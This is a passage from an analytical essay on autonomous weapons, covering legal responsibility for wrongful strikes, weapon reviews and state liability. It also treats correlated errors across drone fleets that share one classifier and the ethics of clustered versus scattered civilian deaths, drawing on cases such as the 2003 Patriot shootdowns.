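Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft understood the situation and had reasons for the bombing, so it was not a mistake. A classifier that mistakes a tractor for a truck is a different case. Sparrow treats merely unreliable weapons much as the law treats artillery, where whoever decides to fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target. On this view, the officer remains responsible for even a bizarre misidentification, so there is no responsibility gap. There is a gap only if the machine really makes its own choices, and it is doubtful that a classifier with a threshold does.

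Heller's reply applies to any kind of machine. He concedes that some errors will be so unexpected that nobody can be convicted, but the same is true when wind carries a bomb into a neighbourhood or when a soldier makes an honest mistake. An accountability gap is an objection to autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap that already exists. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller asks why anyone should prefer the predictable errors of soldiers if the unpredictable errors of machines kill fewer civilians. He puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, and accepts that machines may never be good enough for dense urban fighting.

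This is a strong reply to the claim that autonomous weapons create a wholly new problem, but it measures accountability mainly by criminal convictions, and Sparrow's premise is broader. After Kunduz, the army could discipline members of the crew and ask them what they had believed. It could also discipline the officer who launched a drone, but only for the decision to launch it, and it could not ask anyone what they had taken the tractor for.

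Bo agrees that there is already a gap but objects to treating it as inevitable. It exists partly because lawmakers wrote the law of war crimes mainly to punish intended harm, and partly because governments have little desire to prosecute their own forces for unintended harm. Bo expects courts to shift towards knowledge and risk as the basis of guilt, so that a case would depend on whether the accused could foresee and understand the danger of using the weapon. She also expects more cases about omissions, such as a failure to supervise. The commander in the example would then have to justify accepting five expected wrongful attacks, and a commander of exhausted soldiers would have to justify the comparable risk from them. This is still a prediction, and when Bo wrote in 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

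A shift towards risk could also put the blame on the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation, where automated systems took over more of the flying while responsibility for accidents remained with the pilot. Devitt worries that armed forces will place good soldiers in situations where they have little real choice, and then punish them when civilians die.

Others argue that a responsibility gap appears only where an institution allows one, through what Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, calls "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Filler's model is the navy captain who answers for a collision that happened while she was asleep, because it was her job to build a crew that could sail safely without her. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, makes a similar point about Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with several others, raped and murdered a 14-year-old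 girl and killed her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. None of them could have predicted the particular crime, but they had overwhelming evidence that he shouldn't be trusted with a weapon. Schieman thinks that Green's superiors share the blame without reducing his own, and that commanders who use autonomous weapons will have an even greater duty to foresee harm.

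Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a high-ranking person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machines do. This would give families someone to hold to account. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty, so a criminal court shouldn't convict someone merely for having agreed.

Filler also says that a weapon nobody can reliably understand in a given setting can't be used ethically or legally. Taken literally, this would rule out the one-in-1,000 drone even where aircrews make twice as many mistakes. But he also argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI weapon in favour of a familiar but less discriminating method isn't morally innocent. The two positions are compatible if "understand" means knowing how often and under what conditions a weapon fails, without necessarily being able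 to explain every failure.

### Reviewing a weapon before it is used

Institutions can best prevent such failures before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A weapon that can't be directed at a specific military objective is unlawful everywhere. More often, a reviewer would approve a weapon with limits, such as allowing its use on open roads but not in towns. States don't have to publish their reviews.

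To a reviewer, the "one in 1,000" error rate is only an estimate. If the drone made two mistakes on 2,000 test vehicles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 8,000 to one in 280 (the 95 percent confidence interval). For testers to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the drone would have to make no mistakes on about 3,000 civilian vehicles in a row. Even that result would apply only to similar vehicles in similar conditions. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* warns against treating reliability as a simple measure.

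The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own rules. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing and designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and many need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive sets no maximum error rate and has no separate rules for baffling errors. A weapon with failures that no engineer can explain would satisfy it if testing showed such failures were rare enough for the officials to accept.

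Soldiers don't go through a comparable review. They train and take tests, but no law requires an army to measure how often its infantry mistake farmers for fighters. An armed force may therefore know its drones' error rate but not its soldiers', which makes the drones' mistakes easier to foresee and easier to blame on someone. That could tempt officials to avoid measuring error rates, so failing to test a weapon properly has to count as a fault in itself. Bo raises the possibility that individual reviewers could be criminally liable for a serious failure.

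In 2023, members of the UN convention on conventional weapons also asked a group of experts to draft elements of an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The December 2025 version of the group's *Rolling Text* would allow the use of such weapons only in accordance with IHL, and would have states refrain from making or acquiring any that can't comply. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign group, welcomed a paragraph that rules out transferring responsibility to machines. In a UN transcript of the September 2026 session, one delegation supported the text's prerequisites of reliability, predictability and traceability. Another, also in a UN transcript, welcomed the addition of explainability and wanted tests that reflect the unpredictability of real combat.

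No weapon or soldier could meet a predictability requirement to foresee each error, but the drone in the example might meet one that required only a known error rate under stated conditions. An explainability requirement would go further and could exclude a weapon because its errors are alien, even if they are rarer than a soldier's. Nobody asks soldiers to meet that standard, and the experiments on how people explain their own choices suggest that many would fail it.

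The experts adopted their report on September 4, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). More than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, and Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the November review conference. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status remains unsettled, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

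### Compensation without a culprit

An error can kill people even when the commander, developer and reviewer all acted reasonably. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, argues that criminal law is ill-suited to such cases. Someone who deploys an autonomous weapon without intending harm or acting recklessly has committed no war crime, and Crootof thinks these weapons are too useful to ban. She compares the situation to the Industrial Revolution, when machines accidentally injured many people and courts developed modern tort law, which makes those who cause harm pay for it. She proposes that states should likewise be liable for "war torts", which she defines as serious violations of IHL that give rise to state responsibility.

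States already owe compensation for violations by their armed forces under Article 91 of the protocol, though victims have few ways to claim it. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) argues that a state remains responsible for what its autonomous weapons do because a commander authorised their use. But a mistake made after every feasible precaution may not violate IHL, so a rule that covers only violations would leave out the five families. To include them, states would have to accept strict liability, which means paying for the harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Crootof argues for strict liability and notes that the legal scholar Michael Reisman had earlier proposed compensating civilians for unintended injuries even when nobody had broken the law of war.

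Space law offers a precedent for strict liability. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, regardless of fault. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million. Nobody had to find out whose mistake had brought the satellite down. Strict liability would have a considerable advantage for alien errors, because victims' families wouldn't have to explain a classifier that its own makers don't understand. They would only have to show that the weapon hit the victims and that the victims weren't lawful targets. Strict liability would also give a state a financial reason to reduce errors whose cause it doesn't yet know.

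Compensation can't replace blame where someone deserves it, and a rich state might come to see the payments as a running cost. Payments can also value lives unequally. In 1996, without admitting liability, the United States agreed to pay families $300,000 for each wage earner killed on Iran Air Flight 655 and $150,000 for each other victim. A flat sum for every death would avoid that. The duty to pay should also cover mistakes by soldiers. If it applied only to autonomous weapons, a state could save money by replacing the drone with aircrews who misidentify twice as many vehicles.

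## One flaw repeated across a fleet

A commander who expects an average of five wrongful attacks a month may never see a month with exactly five. If all the drones run the same classifier, the attacks may cluster, with none for many months and then dozens in a day. This is the point behind Dawes's comparison of a letter with a tweet, and a short formula makes it precise.

### How copies share a mistake

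A trained classifier is essentially a large file of numbers. If a manufacturer loads the same file into 1,000 drones, they will all have the same blind spots and return practically the same scores for an identical image. Suppose the classifier mistakes a farm trailer under a green tarpaulin for a rocket launcher. One drone may destroy one trailer, but a thousand drones over farmland at harvest time may destroy hundreds before anyone traces the mistake to the tarpaulins.

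In practice, no two drones receive the same image. One may approach from the front and another from above, and Shaya's radar tests showed how much a network's answers can depend on the viewing angle. A thermal camera may not register the tarpaulin's colour. Some drones may still run last month's software, and a flaw that appears only in snow does no harm in a dry region. Each difference reduces the number of drones that make the same error. It also makes the flaw harder to find in advance, because testers have to try the right combination of angle, sensor, software version and weather.

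### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Let *n* be the number of weapons, each of which makes one decision, and let *p* be the probability that any one of them errs. Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two weapons. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together or not at all. The expected number of errors is *np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number of errors scatters around that average, is:

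Variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Each weapon can be scored 1 if it errs and 0 if it doesn't. Each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the total score of *n* independent weapons has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Correlation adds *ρp*(1 − *p*) for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of weapons, and adding the two parts gives the formula.

If each of 1,000 weapons has an error probability of 0.001, the expected number of errors is 1, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, there will usually be none, one or two, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If they are fully correlated, there is a 99.9 percent chance of no errors and a 0.1 percent chance of 1,000. Full correlation raises the variance from about 1 to 999.

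Real fleets fall in between. In a simple model, a trigger such as the first snow appears with some probability and causes some share of the fleet to err. If the trigger is rare, *ρ* is close to that share. The expected number of errors is still 1 in every row of the table.

| Share of the fleet that errs when the trigger appears | Chance of the trigger | Errors when it appears | *ρ* | Standard deviation |
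|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 in 10 | about 10 | 0.009 | 3.2 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 100 | about 100 | 0.099 | 10.0 |
| 100 percent | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 31.6 |

Different angles, sensors and software versions might move a fleet from the bottom row to the middle one. That would be a large improvement, but a fleet with a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100 wrongful attacks is still very far from one whose errors are independent.

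A bigger fleet doesn't solve the problem. As the fleet grows, the share of weapons that err approaches *p* if errors are independent, but if they are correlated, the variance of that share never falls below *ρp*(1 − *p*). *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a related result for fleets of AI agents that share one model. As agents are added, the risks peculiar to each one average out, but the risk from a common shock doesn't shrink.

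Ordinary testing can easily miss this. If a drone makes no mistakes on 3,000 test vehicles, that is good evidence about *p* in those conditions but no evidence about *ρ*. To estimate *ρ*, testers would have to fly many drones together in many conditions and record how often they failed at the same time, and they could still leave out the condition that triggers the shared flaw.

### Scharre on damage before correction

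*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the fullest early treatment of this danger. It examines only whether autonomous weapons are safe to use, leaving aside law and morality. Its central concept is damage potential, the harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it. This depends on the weapon's armament, surroundings, speed, ammunition and range, and on how long the correction takes.

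Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars, supposing that all four run the same flawed targeting program. The first is the HARM, an American missile that flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has chosen. It has little time to find a wrong target, and after one bad shot the crew can hold back the next missile. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target, but it destroys itself in its only attack. The other two are hypothetical drones with several missiles each. One needs a person to approve each target, so that person can stop it after a first mistake. The other is fully autonomous and might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours, attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles.

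Commanders then have to add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in use, because a software flaw in one is probably in all of them. A simple estimate is:

Harm before recall = engagement rate × error rate × time to detection

If a fleet makes 200 attacks an hour, 5 percent of them are wrongful and six hours pass before anyone notices, it will have made 200 × 0.05 × 6 = 60 wrongful attacks. Noticing after one hour would reduce this to 10. To get the same reduction through accuracy alone, engineers would have to cut the error rate to about 0.8 percent.

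The estimate assumes that the attacks stop as soon as someone detects the problem. But people must also realise that the mistakes have a common cause and then get an order to the drones. If the 60 attacks are spread across 50 units, most units will see only one or two and may put them down to bad luck. Hathaway and Khan found militaries treating wrongful strikes as separate misfortunes in this way. Someone has to collect the reports in one place before anyone can see a pattern. Even then, drones without a radio link will continue until they land, crash or explode. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper that urges Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, points out that the conditions that make autonomy most useful, such as lost communications, also remove the human fail-safe.

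Scharre's example of a simultaneous failure involves fighter jets, not weapons that choose their own targets. Eight F-22s were on their first deployment to the Pacific when their computers failed as they crossed the international date line. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), the 2007 malfunction disabled their navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. All eight jets had the same software and met the same trigger, so their failures were almost perfectly correlated.

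Scharre argues that people, unlike machines, are idiosyncratic, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. This is a good reason to think that *ρ* is well below 1 for soldiers, but not that it is zero. The shooting experiments found biases that many people share, and at Minab several reviewers relied on the same database entry. A correlation of only 0.01 between the errors of 1,000 soldiers would make the variance about eleven times as large as it would be with independent errors.

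One person can also repeat a mistake. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, though all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* described later reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have launched all three missiles. If those reports are right, one misjudgement probably brought down three aircraft. But a pilot can repeat a mistake only until the aircraft runs out of missiles, while a software flaw can affect every aircraft that runs the program.

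### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in Iraq are the best-documented case of a shared fault in weapons that identify targets.

The battery that hit the Tornado had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the British inquiry, and the operator accepted the classification. The system that should have recognised the Tornado as friendly also failed. Both weaknesses were known beforehand. Scharre recounts that a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted the identification system's poor performance in many exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Jeffrey Ding writes in *Machine Failing* (2024) that testers knew Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the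 fault or told operators about it in training.

Within about two days, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, without killing anyone. Patriots shot down the F/A-18 on April 2, after interference between radars probably caused a battery to detect a ballistic missile that didn't exist. In Scharre's account, commanders had put the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for the missile, without realising or remembering that it was in automatic mode, and it fired. In the study cited by Brookings, the operator instead approved a recommendation to fire. In both accounts, the battery fired without anyone establishing that the missile was real.

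An army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". According to SpaceNews, the task force put more of the blame on the design, concluding that the batteries had too much autonomy and that their crews should have had a greater part in choosing targets. Ding traces the problem to the development process, in which the army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, heard from soldiers only when it was too late to change the basic design. He argues that even experienced crews would have had very little time or information with which to overrule the computer.

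The Patriot fleet shared one fault, but it caused deaths only in combination with local conditions, such as a failed identification signal or radars too close together. This helps explain why there weren't more shootdowns, though some 60 batteries were in Iraq and the task force estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The correlation between the batteries' errors was therefore fairly low. Even so, by Scharre's count, two of the Patriots' 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

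The operators approved a wrong identification, but people also limited the damage by putting the batteries on standby after the first loss. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft. Nobody can test that claim, but it is plausible for the fault that killed the Tornado's crew, because batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. The F/A-18 was lost in rarer circumstances, which Scharre thinks would probably not have recurred.

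### Algorithmic monoculture

An armed force that uses the same AI model everywhere creates a predictable single point of failure. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) compares this to a farmer planting a single variety of wheat, who can lose the whole crop to one disease. Developers often end up with only one "best" model for a given set of data. The paper argues that commercial developers have little reason to build alternatives because they compete on performance, not on how well a system survives an attack.

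Computer scientists have studied similar problems in hiring and lending. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a sudden failure. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same pool of applicants, and each can use its own recruiters or an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two firms together make worse hires than if both had relied on recruiters. When both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on the same list and gets no fresh opinion of the remaining applicants.

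This result doesn't carry over directly to weapons. The loss arises because the firms choose from the same applicants, so 1,000 drones that each look at a different vehicle would not incur it. The result is more relevant when one drone is supposed to check another's target, since a second copy of the same classifier doesn't provide an independent check either. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like evidence of reliability.

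In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues compared how often the same people received a bad result from every system with how often this would happen by chance. Systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers had adapted it. Two drones with separately trained classifiers might therefore endanger the same farmer because their makers used the same training images.

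New models may make such overlap more common. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many AI agents will run on a few similar models, because few organisations can afford to build the most advanced ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of models which found that more capable models make more correlated errors. Those findings concern general-purpose models, and small classifiers made for cheap drones may behave differently.

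Sharing a model can also reduce the number of victims. Suppose 1,000 civilians each pass ten drones in a day, and each drone has a 1 percent chance of misidentifying a given civilian. If the drones err independently, about 96 civilians will be misidentified at least once. If the drones are identical and have the same view, only about ten civilians will be misidentified, but all ten drones will misidentify them. Those civilians might all drive the same make of van, and taking a different road past another drone would not help them.

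Drones that share information can also spread errors to one another. If one drone labels a bus as a troop carrier and sends that label to the others, they may attack the bus without making the mistake themselves. If each wrongful attack leads to an average of *m* more, and *m* is below 1, one initial error results in an average of 1 / (1 − *m*) wrongful attacks. That is two when *m* is 0.5 and ten when *m* is 0.9. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* finds a sharp threshold at *m* = 1, above which a failure can spread through a large part of a fleet. Dividing the fleet into groups that don't share labels would keep *m* down.

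### Recall and software updates

When every drone has the same flaw, one correction can fix them all. If an army finds that its soldiers mistake pipes for weapons, it has to retrain thousands of people, some of whom will forget. Engineers who find the tarpaulin flaw could install a corrected classifier overnight on every drone in reach. Ding reports that the US Air Force patched its flight-planning software during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, as the operation outgrew what the program could handle. Correcting a classifier is harder than patching a planning tool, because retraining it on trailers may change how it classifies ambulances.

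A correction also has to arrive in time. In February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia. The system's clock had drifted by about a third of a second over 100 hours of continuous running, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack. Ding explains that they hadn't prioritized it because they didn't expect anyone to run the system for so long without restarting it.

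Restarting the computer would have reset the clock, so the battery did not need to wait for the patch. Commanders can likewise act before a flaw is fixed, by grounding the drones, keeping them away from farms or removing rocket launchers from the target list. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* assumes that something will go wrong "sooner or later" and says that people or other machines must be able to intervene in time. For drones without a radio link, the nearest substitute for intervention is to launch them in small groups and examine the results before launching more.

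An update can also put a new flaw into every weapon at once. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. In *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and Robert warn that a single military update could cause a similar cascade, as new software reaches the forces faster than testers can examine it.

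Software companies reduce this risk by sending an update to a few users first. If a faulty update would cause 60 wrongful attacks across the fleet, installing it on 5 percent of the drones would cause about three. But a small trial can miss a rare flaw. If 50 drones make 20 decisions each and the flaw causes an error in one decision in 1,000, there is a 37 percent chance that the trial will produce no errors. During the trial, the other 950 drones also keep flying with any flaw the update was meant to fix.

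The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also requires regression testing after software changes, which means repeating earlier tests to check that the new version hasn't broken anything that used to work. These tests take time, and an army under attack will be tempted to shorten them. If its drones have just hit three tractors, the army can instead keep the drones away from farmland until the tests are finished. It will miss some targets, but it won't expose civilians there to a classifier that is still being tested.

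## Whether clustered wrongful deaths are worse than scattered ones

A flaw shared by a whole fleet can cluster wrongful deaths without changing their expected number. Economists and philosophers who study public risks, such as epidemics and nuclear accidents, have long disagreed about whether clustering makes the deaths worse.

### Two policies with equal expected deaths

Suppose a region has ten villages of 100 people each, and a commander can attack enemy forces there with aircrews or with drones. The aircrews make unrelated mistakes, so each villager has an independent 1 percent chance of dying in a wrongful attack. The drones share one classifier, and there is a one in ten chance that a flaw in it makes them wrongly kill everyone in one village, with each village equally likely. Otherwise they wrongly kill nobody. Under either policy, the expected number of wrongful deaths is ten and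 each villager's risk is 1 percent.

| What matters | Better policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | Neither | Ten under both |
| Avoiding catastrophes | Aircrews | They would kill more than 20 people in fewer than one campaign in 500 |
| Sparing people bereavement | Drones | Families die or survive together |
| Preserving communities | Aircrews | No village disappears |
| Avoiding reprisals | Probably aircrews | A destroyed village is more likely to provoke one |
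| Spreading risk fairly | Neither, or aircrews if the flaw always strikes the same village | Everyone's risk is equal only if any village could be hit |
| Avoiding grave individual wrongs | Aircrews, if one careless act behind 100 deaths is worse than 100 careless acts | One release decision could cause all the drones' wrongful deaths |
| Deaths over many years | Drones, if engineers can remove the flaw | Aircrews go on making mistakes |

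One argument for counting only expected deaths is that dying is no worse for a victim if 99 neighbours die the same day. Villagers who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer either policy, so it is unclear on whose behalf the commander would reject the drones. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, found that the most common formulas for judging social policies also rate clustered and scattered deaths as equally bad, even when the formulas give extra weight to the people who are worst off.

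### Aversion to catastrophe

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the policy whose death toll varies less, when the average toll is the same. A simple way to express it is to score each outcome as the number of deaths raised to some power, then compare the average scores. With a power of 1, only expected deaths count. With a power of 2, the aircrews score about 110 and the drones 1,000, so the drones count as about nine times as bad.

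Squaring the number of deaths has uncomfortable consequences. The commander would accept 31 certain deaths (a score of 961) to avoid the ten expected from the drones. The hundredth death in a village would also count 199 times as much as the death of someone killed alone (100² − 99² = 199), which would be hard to justify to the lone victim's family.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose example Rheinberger and Treich discuss, compares three problems with 200 expected deaths each. One will certainly kill 200 people, another has an even chance of killing 400, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would deal with the third first, because losing about two thirds of all Americans would be far more than a million times as bad as losing 200. His argument is persuasive mainly because a country might never recover from such a loss. It gives no reason to think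 that 100 deaths are more than 100 times as bad as one, unless they also do harm beyond the loss of those lives.

Surveys offer little support for catastrophe aversion. Rheinberger and Treich collected 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. People tended to accept the more catastrophic option in 13, avoided it in three, and were mixed in the other three. In one study, 222 people were asked whether 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground would be worse in a single accident or spread across separate ones. Twenty percent said the single accident would be worse, and 67 percent said the separate accidents would be.

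The public often pays more attention to clustered deaths than to scattered ones. Zeckhauser (1996), in *The Economics of Catastrophes*, observes that a 1994 plane crash near Pittsburgh counted as a catastrophe, but the thousand or so deaths in car crashes that week did not. Wording can also reverse people's answers. In a well-known problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, 72 percent preferred a certain result to a gamble when the options were described as lives saved, but 78 percent preferred the gamble when the same options were described as deaths. Headlines and surveys are therefore poor guides to how much clustering matters.

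### How fairness can favour larger disasters

People who dislike catastrophes often also want everyone to face a similar risk. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that these two aims conflict. Suppose a shepherd has a three in four chance of dying in a wrongful attack and a teacher has a one in four chance, independently of each other. The chance that both die is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. If the commander changes the patrol routes so that each has a one in two chance, the expected number of deaths is still one, but the chance that both die rises to 4/16. The chance that both survive also rises from 3/16 to 4/16.

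In general, let the two people's risks of death be *p* and *q*, with *p* the larger, and move *δ* of risk from the first person to the second. The chance that both die changes from *pq* to (*p* − *δ*)(*q* + *δ*), an increase of *δ*(*p* − *q* − *δ*). This increase is positive as long as the transfer doesn't leave the second person at greater risk than the first. Anyone who always prefers more equal risks must therefore accept a more variable death toll.

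If one person in a group of 100 bears all the risk, that person is certain to die and the other 99 are safe. If all 100 share the risk equally, each has a 1 percent chance of dying, and there is a 26 percent chance of two or more deaths. When Hammerton and colleagues put this choice to 118 people for *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), 100 approved of sacrificing one unidentified person. But in a later replication, 42 of 53 people preferred to share the risk.

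Keeney's result assumes that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that it can fail when they are not. In one of their examples, two people have independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, so the chance that both die is 1/8. A policy that gives each a risk of 3/8 would raise that chance to 3/8 if they always died together, but lower it to zero if they never did. A policy can therefore make risks fairer while also making catastrophes less likely.

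For weapons, correlation matters far more than Keeney's conflict. If the aircrews' mistakes all fell on one village, with a 10 percent risk for each resident, the variance of the death toll would be 9. Spreading the same total risk over all ten villages raises it only to 9.9, whereas the drones' variance is 900. Bernard and colleagues describe a similar civilian case, in which better navigation systems even out the risks between good and bad drivers, but a software bug crashes every car on the same date. A common classifier could protect villagers from the worst aircrews while exposing them all to the same program's errors.

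### Families, villages and reprisals

Clustered deaths can destroy a community that would survive the same number of scattered deaths. If a whole village dies, nobody remains to farm its land, look after its graves or claim compensation. Someone who counts all expected harm, and not only deaths, can accept that this makes clustered deaths worse without adopting catastrophe aversion, because the loss of the village is a further harm.

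But scattered deaths leave more people in mourning. Suppose every village consists of 20 families of five. Under the aircrews, about 39 people on average would survive the death of someone in their household. Under the drones, nobody would, because each family would live or die together. The economist Thomas Schelling made the same point about a family of four that must fly, knowing that one of four aircraft is defective. Each member's chance of survival is the same however they divide up, but if they fly together, almost no one will be left to grieve. Clustering can therefore reduce bereavement within families while doing more damage to villages.

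Errors with a common cause can kill people from different families and communities. A classifier that mistakes farm trailers for rocket launchers might kill 100 farmers in 100 villages on one day, without destroying any village. The human mistake in Kabul, by contrast, killed ten members of one family with one missile. How many relatives or neighbours die together depends on where people are, how large the explosion is and whether the weapons share a flaw.

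Reprisals can also make a cluster worse, and their effect is easier to measure. Suppose the enemy retaliates only if more than 50 civilians die at once, and kills 100 people when it does. The aircrews would almost never provoke it, but the drones would have a one in ten chance of doing so, which raises their expected death toll from 10 to 20. A burst of identical mistakes may also look like a deliberate offensive, since an opponent who sees dozens of farms burning within hours has little reason to suspect a software fault.

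But the effect depends on the opponent. About two weeks after the Vincennes killed 290 people on Flight 655, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq. A steady series of small wrongful attacks may also create more lasting hatred than one disaster followed by an apology. Commanders should count the risk of reprisals when they can estimate it, but that risk doesn't justify a fixed penalty for every cluster.

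### When a flaw follows a group

The drones in the example could strike any village. Suppose instead that the flaw responds to a pattern on shawls that only one village wears. The expected number of deaths is still ten, but the 100 people in that village now each have a 10 percent risk and the other 900 have none. The total doesn't reflect the villagers' complaint that they bear all the danger of a policy that may benefit only others. Keeney describes this kind of unfairness in *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, where one group lives with the hazards of a power plant and another gets the electricity.

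Most people seem to accept this complaint. In a study that Rheinberger and Treich recount, 53 participants divided a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each with a 10 percent risk of death, or give all the serum to the 50 northerners, leaving them with a 5 percent risk and the southerners with a 15 percent risk. Ten people would die on average either way, and all but one participant chose equal doses.

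Unfairness to a group is a separate complaint from the worry about catastrophes. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, shows this by comparing risks that strike everyone together, risks that strike people separately and risks that always fall on the same person. Someone who cares only about avoiding catastrophes will object to risks that strike everyone together, while someone who cares only about equal chances will object to those that always fall on the same person. A prejudiced army whose soldiers shoot members of one ethnic group on different days treats that group unfairly without causing a cluster.

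Whether people chose the risk also matters. Bovens argues that a government may reasonably protect urban cyclists before base-jumpers, because the jumpers accepted a high risk. Civilians don't accept a comparable risk by wearing traditional dress or driving a common make of van, and they can't change their skin colour.

Sharing a classifier isn't enough to create this unfairness. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which concerns fields such as hiring and lending, casts doubt on the claim that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of systemic exclusion. For weapons, it matters more whether the errors correlate with a trait that people share, which can happen even if every drone has a different classifier. An armed force can check for this by measuring error rates for each group, and the complaint against the force is strongest if it could have checked and didn't.

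### One careless decision and a hundred slips

A software manager who releases a classifier without testing it in snow may cause 100 deaths with one decision. A hundred soldiers who each fire without a second look may together cause the same number. The manager seems guilty of a graver wrong than any one of the soldiers, which might suggest that the clustered deaths are worse too.

The manager had more reason to be careful. In the example of the ten villages, a test that revealed the flaw would save ten lives on average. If a second look prevents one wrongful death in a hundred cases, it saves 0.01 lives on average. Skipping the test is therefore much harder to excuse than skipping the second look, even if the test takes weeks and the second look takes seconds.

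But this compares one manager with one soldier. A hundred careless soldiers have committed a hundred wrongs, and it isn't obvious that these add up to less than what the manager did. Luck complicates the comparison further, since nine out of ten equally careless managers would have killed nobody. A careless software release is worse when the possible disaster is larger, even if no disaster follows. That is a reason to demand more from the people who approve software, but not to give the victims' deaths extra weight.

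The public may not enforce that demand. In a survey that Rheinberger and Treich describe, participants held planners accountable for many small accidents but treated rare, large ones as random. If people thought about a fleet the same way, they would excuse the manager whose one decision mattered most.

### Finding a flaw once and removing it everywhere

A flaw shared by a fleet of machines is easier to remove than scattered human errors, because one correction can fix the whole fleet. Machines and humans expected to cause the same number of wrongful deaths in one campaign can therefore cause very different numbers over time.

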